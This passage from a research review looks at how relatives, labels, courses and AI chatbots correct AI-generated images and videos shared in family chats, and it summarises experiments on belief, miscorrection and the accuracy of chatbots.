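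That is a much bigger fall than any comment from an ordinary user produced in the survey experiments, and the procedure partly explains it. The researchers themselves told participants which headlines were false and asked them to base their new ratings on that information. They also showed the corrections and the second set of headlines without the pictures, whereas a family member who scrolls up sees the video again, directly above the niece's reply. The study is therefore good evidence that a realistic fake is not especially resistant to a clear correction, but it did not test what happens while the picture is still in view.

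Correction may also change people's feelings less when a fake is unpleasant than when it is pleasant. *Deepfake smiles matter less* reports that angry faces affected viewers much as real ones do even when viewers presumed they were generated, while presumed fake smiles lost some of their effect. If this applies beyond faces, telling an aunt that a touching baby picture is generated may spoil it for her, but an uncle may stay nearly as angry after learning that an infuriating clip is generated. The laboratory study measured brief reactions to faces, not opinions of a person, so this is only a possible mechanism.

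The most complete correction in this literature is the debriefing that researchers give participants after deceiving them. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested political deepfakes made by the research team on 443 people, comparing them with text and synthetic audio versions of the same false scandals. The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals and in some cases reduced stated voting intentions by up to 20%, although they were not consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people confirmed that the debriefing had worked and found no lasting change in participants' beliefs or memories. A debriefing leaves little to argue about because it comes from the people who made the fake, and the closest a relative can come to that is sharing the maker's own post.

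### "This is AI" and "this is false"

Whether a picture is AI-generated is a separate question from whether the claim it illustrates is true, since a generated picture can illustrate a true claim and a real one can illustrate a lie. Replying "this is AI" therefore corrects a belief about how the picture was made, whereas "this is false" corrects the claim.

| Picture | Claim | Example | What a relative needs to say |
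|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | True | The Nepal flood video | The footage is fake, but the flood happened |
| Generated | False | The spinning airliner | The footage is fake, and there was no accident |
| Genuine | False | An old flood photograph posted as today's | The picture is real, but it shows another flood |
| Genuine | True | A neighbour's own film of the flood | Nothing, and "it's AI" would be a miscorrection |

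*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of correction in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had a label about how the image was made, such as "AI-generated", and others had a label about its reliability, such as "false" or "manipulated". Participants did an unrelated task before rating the post's main claim.

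Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The effect of "AI-generated" was statistically different from that of "manipulated" but not from that of "false". In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

Labels that mentioned only AI tended to have little effect on how likely people said they were to share, like or comment on the post. This makes sense if people share pictures because they are funny or moving, since generated pictures can be too. A niece who wants to change what her uncle forwards would probably have to tell him that people in his other groups will think the picture is real.

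Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Messages labeled as written by AI persuaded readers as much as those labeled as written by a human expert, even though most readers believed the labels. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a video of a flood is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so being called AI-generated discredits a picture more than an essay.

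Correcting generated media can also make people doubt true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 simulated posts, divided equally among the four combinations in the table, and asked whether each claim was true. AI labels reduced belief in false claims with generated images, as intended, but also in true ones. Participants apparently took "the picture is generated" to mean "the story is untrue". The niece risks the same misunderstanding if she writes only "that's AI" under the flood video.

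AI labels also affected posts without them. When other posts were labelled, participants found false claims with genuine photographs more credible, perhaps because they assumed that unlabelled pictures had been checked. The same could happen in a family. If one member always points out generated videos, the others may take her silence as approval and be more likely to believe a false caption on an old photograph. The effect may be weaker in families, though, because the participants knew that the platform had a labelling system, whereas relatives are unlikely to assume that one person checks everything.

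### Who attaches the label

Labels from different sources usually differ in wording too, because a platform says "made with AI" and a fact-checker says "false". Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, separated the two. In April 2025, 1,018 Dutch adults each saw one of ten invented posts with an image made by Grok, such as the Frisian Islands under water or refugees' tents filling a public park. One group saw no label, and the others saw one from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other readers ("Readers added context"). All three labels said that AI had created the photo and that the claim was misleading.

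Average agreement that the event had happened, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with a label from the AI system, 2.76 with one from the fact-checkers and 2.69 with one from the readers. The overall differences were not statistically significant, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that generated images are harder to correct than text.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. With about 255 people in each group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly ±0.35 points. The falls of 0.23 and 0.31 points for the first two labels are therefore consistent with either no effect or a fall of 0.4 to 0.5 points, the equivalent of the American labels' average effect on this scale. The experiment also had no text version of the posts to compare with the images.

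The readers' note is the closest of the three to peer correction. On the immigration posts, it significantly lowered agreement, from 3.31 to 2.56, and it reduced the images' credibility most among people hostile to immigration. Those people found the images more credible to begin with, so a correction had more to undo, as with the rumours in the Indian chat experiment. The note did not significantly lower belief in the climate posts. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people who distrust institutions may accept a correction more easily from other users.

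Trust in ordinary people may not explain the whole effect, because many participants may not have registered that readers wrote the note. Seeing the note was a much weaker predictor of remembering its source than seeing either of the other labels was. One or two significant results could also have arisen by chance, since there were two topics, two outcomes and three labels.

### Calling genuine footage fake

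Mistakenly correcting a genuine video can also reduce belief in it, at least in some conditions. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached the deepfake warning to the genuine video of Carter's confession, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning, and 66% of participants judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 90%. In the third experiment, belief in the influencer's guilt was also lower with the false warning (1.56, compared with 2.00), but the difference was not statistically significant.

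This comes close to testing the liar's dividend, since some viewers of a genuine and damaging clip were told it was fake. But the warning seemed to come from the platform. A denial from Carter might have persuaded fewer people, because he had an obvious motive to lie. A niece who mistakenly tells her family that a real clip is a deepfake is better placed to persuade them than Carter would be, because she has nothing to gain.

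The general reminder also lowered belief in the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not make people more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. It lowered belief in the deepfake about twice as much, by 1.41 points compared with 0.69. That would mean people had become better at telling real from fake, but the groups had only about 40 people each and the experiment could not establish that the two drops differed. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they may make people cynical about all video. The young man in Delhi gave this kind of reminder when he warned his family that anyone could edit videos.

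### Comments under generated pictures on Facebook

Researchers supplied all these corrections and made sure that participants saw them. Public comments under generated images give some idea of what people write unprompted. In the spring of 2025, Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest collected 146 generated images from 12 Facebook pages, along with their comments. He removed comments that were meaningless or seemed to come from automated accounts, and sorted the remaining 8,922 (Setionago, 2026, *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*).

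About six in ten comments were birthday wishes (22%), encouragement (20%) or religious messages (17%), often addressed to people who did not exist. Pictures of conflict between ethnic groups and some pictures of neglected birthdays drew more scepticism or less engagement. Correction was not among the main kinds of comment, though the figures don't include a rate for it. The warm comments may have discouraged correction, because a large number of them can make it look as if other people have verified a picture.

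Anyone who did object may have had their comment deleted. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images and classed many of the owners as spammers or scammers. Such owners have a reason to delete a comment that says "this is AI", and Facebook lets them. Other people will have recognised that the picture was generated and scrolled on, and a few of the birthday wishes may have been jokes.

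The comments are therefore a poor guide to how many people were fooled, but they give a reasonable idea of what a newcomer to the page would have read. An aunt who found one of these pictures would have seen mostly congratulations. If she then sent the picture to her family, the comments would not have gone with it, so the first correction her relatives saw would have had to come from someone in the family.

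### What can be inferred about a relative's correction

Labels on generated images lower belief by about as much as comments on written claims do, measured in standard deviations. The figures for comments come from the British experiment with sceptical replies under 48 short claims. The Dutch figure for labels is the fall of 0.38 points divided by the standard deviation of all the answers.

| Correction | Item | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
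|---|---|---|
| Doubting comment | Written claim | 0.12 |
| Flat denial in a comment | Written claim | 0.23 |
| "AI-generated" label (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Generated image | 0.14 |
| "False" label (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Generated image | 0.23 |
| Label saying "AI" and "could mislead" (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Generated image | 0.34 |
| Readers' note saying "AI" and "misleading" (Weikmann and colleagues) | Generated image | 0.19 |

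The studies used different people, scales and subjects, so the order of the rows means little. But nothing in them suggests that corrections which work modestly on text stop working on realistic false pictures. A reasonable guess is that onlookers in a family chat would lower their belief in a generated image by a similar small amount. This guess is less certain for video, because the labelling experiments used still images and the video experiments mostly measured guilt or reputation. There is hardly any evidence on generated voice notes.

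A relative's correction could be weaker than a warning label. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read the warning before they pressed play, but the uncle and most of the cousins will have watched the video before the niece replies. In the British hit-and-run experiments, people had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, whereas the family can skip the niece's reply. A platform or fact-checker can also claim some expertise, while the niece's cousins know that she has been wrong before.

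A relative may also have advantages over a warning label. Most people who accepted Clark and Lewandowsky's warning explained their belief by pointing to something they had noticed in the video, and fewer mentioned the warning. They seem to have wanted to see for themselves. A relative can show them where the video came from, answer the objection that it looks real, and tell them what happened, none of which a label can do. *Collab* (2026) proposes a system in which social media users annotate deepfake videos together. This is closer to a conversation with a relative than a label is, but the users need not know each other.

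An experiment on families would need pairs of relatives who agreed to take part without knowing the study's subject. One of each pair would reply to a generated video with "this is AI", with "this is AI, and here is what happened", or with an ordinary remark. A week later, the researchers would ask the other relative whether the event took place, how they felt about the person shown, and whether they had forwarded the clip. They would need all three answers because a relative could believe the correction, still dislike the person shown, and already have forwarded the clip.

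## Trials of ways to make peer correction more common or more effective

Group members seem to correct very few of the false items they see, so getting more relatives to speak up could do more good than improving what they say. Researchers have tried both by reassuring correctors, redesigning the comment box, teaching people to judge news and giving them a chatbot to consult. Each measure helps with only one or two of the conditions for a successful correction, and most trials recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

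### Encouraging people to speak

In *Observed Correction*, Bode and Vraga describe many social media users, health experts and fact-checkers as "conflicted or constrained correctors" who value correction but worry about its risks. The book draws on eleven experiments, seven surveys and dozens of interviews. It concludes that simple messages addressing some of these worries can make people more willing to respond, but that addressing others would require changes to social media itself.

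Such messages encourage people to speak up but don't help them recognise a fake, so they also embolden people who are wrong. The niece who catches 8 false items in 100 and wrongly suspects 9 true ones might mention only half of her suspicions, making 4 corrections and 4 or 5 miscorrections. A message that persuaded her to mention them all would double both numbers.

People who are willing to correct misinformation also have to do it, and corrections are rare to begin with. In the WhatsApp groups where members corrected at most 1.1% of false items, doubling that rate would lower overall belief in them by about 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

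Coaching people on their wording looks less promising. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested corrections on 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story, so its participants resembled the uncle more than the cousins. The corrections were direct or hedged, with a simple or detailed explanation, and neither choice made much difference. This agrees with *Do the right thing*, which found that tone hardly mattered to onlookers, but not with the British experiment, in which flat denials influenced people more than doubting remarks. The British comments gave no reasons, and firmness may matter less when a correction includes one. If so, the niece's correction would work about as well if she wrote "I think this is generated, because...", and she would have less to take back if she were wrong.

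### Changing the app

*Re-designing Social Media to Promote User Correction of Misinformation* (Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues, 2025) tested two changes to Facebook on 306 British users. Both came from an earlier study, *Motivated by Design* (Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues, 2024), in which users helped devise ways to encourage people to challenge misinformation. One change is a toggle that shows a comment and its writer's name only to the person who posted the item, while everyone else sees only that somebody has questioned it. The other is a "Discuss" section that keeps arguments about accuracy apart from ordinary comments.

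Participants saw mock posts with a trivial falsehood (chewing gum takes seven years to digest) and a dangerous one (drinking bleach can cure serious illnesses). They rated how likely they were to challenge each post using each design. The paper gives the top of the rating scale as 5 in one place and 6 in another.

| Design | Chewing gum claim | Bleach claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existing comments | 2.48 | 3.56 |
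| Private toggle | 2.77 | 3.42 |
| Discuss section | 2.45 | 3.09 |

Only two differences from the existing design were statistically significant. The toggle made people more likely to challenge the trivial claim, and the Discuss section made them less likely to challenge the dangerous one. Participants still rated both new designs as more comfortable, effective and acceptable than the existing one, so liking a feature is weak evidence that people would use it to correct anyone.

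The toggle raised the rating for the chewing gum claim by 0.46 points among the half of participants who were generally unwilling to challenge misinformation, but lowered the rating for the bleach claim by 0.58 points among the willing half. Gurgun and colleagues suggest that people prefer to confront important falsehoods where others can see.

WhatsApp users can already reply privately, so a toggle there would add only the notice to the rest of the group. The notice might make the cousins suspicious, but they would not learn from it what was wrong with the video. In a family of a dozen, they could probably also guess who wrote the comment.

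Another proposal is the question sticker, a ready-made graphic that lets users question a post instead of denying it. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of British and Arab users by Noman and others as showing that question stickers and private comments lead more people to make corrections. The Facebook experiment supports a narrower claim for private comments.

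Some changes need no new software. WhatsApp's read receipts can already show the niece whether her uncle has opened her message, though not whether he paid attention to it. According to *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation*, administrators set the tone of a group and can remove members. An administrator could therefore ask everyone to say where a video came from before posting it. But the Indian users in that study found it stressful to challenge administrators, so the niece may find it harder to correct her uncle if he is the administrator of the family group.

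### Supplying the evidence

A tipline is an account, usually run by fact-checkers, where people can forward a doubtful message and get back a verdict to share. Bode and Vraga similarly recommend that experts prepare "accessible curated evidence" for ordinary users to draw on. Both help a suspicious relative find out the truth. A tipline is also safer than asking a friend, who may pass the message on.

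A verdict, like a link to a fact-check, should help mainly by preventing miscorrections and by making nervous relatives willing to speak up. Voice messages persuaded people in India more than text did, so fact-checkers could send some verdicts that way.

However, a tipline can only answer quickly about items that someone has already checked, so it would have had nothing to send the niece on the evening of the Nepal flood. It works better for old rumours, but people rarely use existing evidence, as was the case in the WhatsApp groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. A tipline also helps only when somebody doubts a message, and others see the answer only if that person posts it.

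Martel and colleagues cite observational research in which people were more likely to delete a rumour they had reshared on Facebook if someone had commented with a link to a fact-check. Large rumours continued to spread, however, and the comments may not have caused all the deletions, because the people who received them may have differed from those who didn't. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people pass a tipline's replies on to their family chat and whether this changes what the family forwards. They could do so by giving some families access to a tipline and asking volunteers to share records of their group's messages.

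### Courses, and whether they change sharing

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger and longer trial than any of these, with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. The researchers randomly chose about half of the villages for a course on health misinformation, taught in four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks. Students in the other villages learned conversational English. In the last misinformation class, students practised correcting a relative, with one playing a parent who shares a false claim at a family dinner and another playing the child.

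In the weeks after the course, the taught students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the other group on discernment when judging accuracy, and 0.21 higher when saying what they would share. About four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 students, and the gain in judging accuracy was still 0.26. It was 0.31 for political stories, which the course had not covered. At first, the taught students were also slightly more doubtful of true statements, but this had disappeared by the later survey. Some of the gain may be due to differences between the teachers, because the researchers recruited teachers for the two courses separately.

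The classes seem to have improved students' ability to recognise falsehoods more than their readiness to correct them. In the survey, students who took the classes said they were less likely to pass on a friend's misinformation but still hesitated to correct the friend, although in the role-play they had practised correcting a parent. Overall, they were also no more likely to make the choices the researchers used to measure commitment, such as volunteering as a "truth ambassador" to dispel rumours in a crisis. Most students had already given the highest possible answers on that measure, which left little room for improvement. Only boys became more willing to act against misinformation.

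The researchers also telephoned one parent or guardian of each of the 2,059 students. Those whose children had taken the course were better at telling true information from false, which is field evidence that what a younger relative learns can pass to an older one. It does not show that the children corrected their parents, who might have read the summary sheets students took home or heard about the lessons, since the homework included family discussions.

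Shorter courses for adults have a weaker record. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person media literacy training during India's 2019 elections, in an experiment with 1,224 participants. Amar and colleagues list this among several one-off sessions that had no effect in India, and cite a six-month programme by Bowles and others as evidence that longer exposure works better. Schoenberger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it is still unclear how to teach the Bihar lessons to adults who have left school. The Bihar team's next study will compare two teaching methods in Brazilian public schools.

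The study of a digital media literacy course for older adults, cited earlier, found that the course made participants more resistant to fake news. But older people already judge written headlines well, so a better headline score may not change what they share. A course should reduce sharing if people share fake news because they lack digital skills, but much less if they share it out of party loyalty or to keep in touch. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of what people posted before and after a course.

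Such records would have contained very little in Bihar, where only 11.5% of the students owned a mobile phone. The trial measured what they said they would share. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* provides evidence about actual behaviour on X. It found that people whose posts received public notes did not detectably post less misleading content afterwards. It also found no clear change in how much they posted each week after their first note, whether their accounts had many or few followers or were old or new. Being corrected therefore does not seem to improve what people post or drive them away. A course teaches much more than a note does, but whether it changes what adults forward remains unknown.

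### Asking an AI assistant

AI assistants could help a family in three ways. The niece could ask one about the video before replying, she could paste its answer into the family chat, or her uncle could discuss the video with one himself.

The third approach has the strongest evidence of changing beliefs. In an experiment by Costello and others, people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot replied respectfully with counterarguments to their particular reasons. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, put the fall in belief at 22% and describe it as durable. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving evidence. A comment under a post works without evidence, and the difference may be that people weigh arguments more carefully in a long conversation.

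Rani and colleagues then tested whether such conversations teach people to judge for themselves. Over four weeks, 67 British and American adults judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. They then judged new pairs without help. Their accuracy on the discussed pairs rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the conversations, but their accuracy on the new pairs was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they recognised fewer fakes.

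The study therefore gives no sign that the conversations built a lasting skill, so an uncle who learns from a chatbot that one flood video is fake should not be expected to recognise the next one. It is weaker evidence that the conversations damaged participants' existing skill. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether scores would have fallen anyway. Participants also took the unaided test at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, had fallen by 6.8 points by the fourth week, but this drop was not statistically significant.

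A pasted chatbot answer loses much of what made these conversations work, because it cannot respond to the uncle's own reasons unless he replies to it. It might still help the niece speak up if he took less offence at a correction from a chatbot than at one from her. Sabouri and colleagues, citing *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, write that people react with less hostility to a correction from an AI than to the same correction from a person.

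One study compared 100 public replies to false posts about vaccines, elections, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. In 50 of them, people corrected the post in their own words, and 36 of these (72%) drew at least one personal attack within 24 hours. The other 50 involved the chatbot Grok, and none drew an attack. Grok may not explain the whole difference, because the study sampled existing replies and the two sets contained different corrections. People who turned to Grok may have been calmer or may have chosen less heated exchanges. Some of them only asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than contradicting someone. Any insults aimed at Grok itself would not have counted as attacks. The sample also excluded corrections that nobody answered, so 72% overstates the risk of an attack for corrections in general.

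The correctors on X were also replying in public about divisive subjects, where attacks may be much more common than in a family. An uncle might feel less embarrassed if a machine contradicted him, or he might resent his niece for bringing one into the conversation. Nobody seems to have tested how relatives react to being corrected by a machine.

### When the assistant is wrong

The success of the AI conversations depended on the chatbot being right. Rani and colleagues first tested 55 items on their system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model since surpassed by newer ones. The system misjudged six items (11%), which the researchers removed before the study began. During the study, participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. If the six items had been kept, the chatbot would presumably have persuaded some people to abandon a correct answer.

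Its accuracy also depended heavily on the information it had. In a preliminary test on a few items, the best version judged all of them correctly when given the image and web search results. Without the search results it was right 43% of the time, and with only the headline it was never right and usually declined to answer. The niece should therefore use an assistant that searches the web, and open the pages it cites.

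A search helps least with recent events. Sabouri and colleagues point out that authoritative sources are rarely available for breaking or disputed claims, which people most need to verify. On the evening of the flood, a search might have found only copies of the generated video and genuine reports of the disaster, which together could have made the video look authentic. Newer models also made mistakes in the detection tests described earlier, judging genuine portraits to be fake and missing generated videos.

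Asking an assistant can also make a family's judgements less independent. If the niece, her aunt and a cousin all ask the same chatbot about the uncle's video, their agreement may look like three separate opinions when it reflects only one. If the chatbot wrongly called the video fake, several relatives would support the miscorrection, and the uncle would find it hard to resist.

How an assistant presents its answer may help people catch such errors. Sabouri and colleagues had 98 people judge 40 claims, with optional advice in one of eight styles. Step-by-step explanations and plain verdicts were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, while the style participants liked best brought no significant gain. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using only five claims for each style, and 26 of the 40 claims were false, so advice that made people more suspicious could look useful.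 Still, a step-by-step answer gives relatives reasoning to check, unlike a verdict alone.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, a second chatbot posing as an expert, or the original chatbot then corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount. People trusted the original chatbot more when it had corrected itself; they rated it 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups.

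In that experiment, the researchers made sure a correction arrived. An assistant that wrongly tells the uncle a real flood video is fake will not usually return to the subject, so a relative would have to notice the mistake and tell him.
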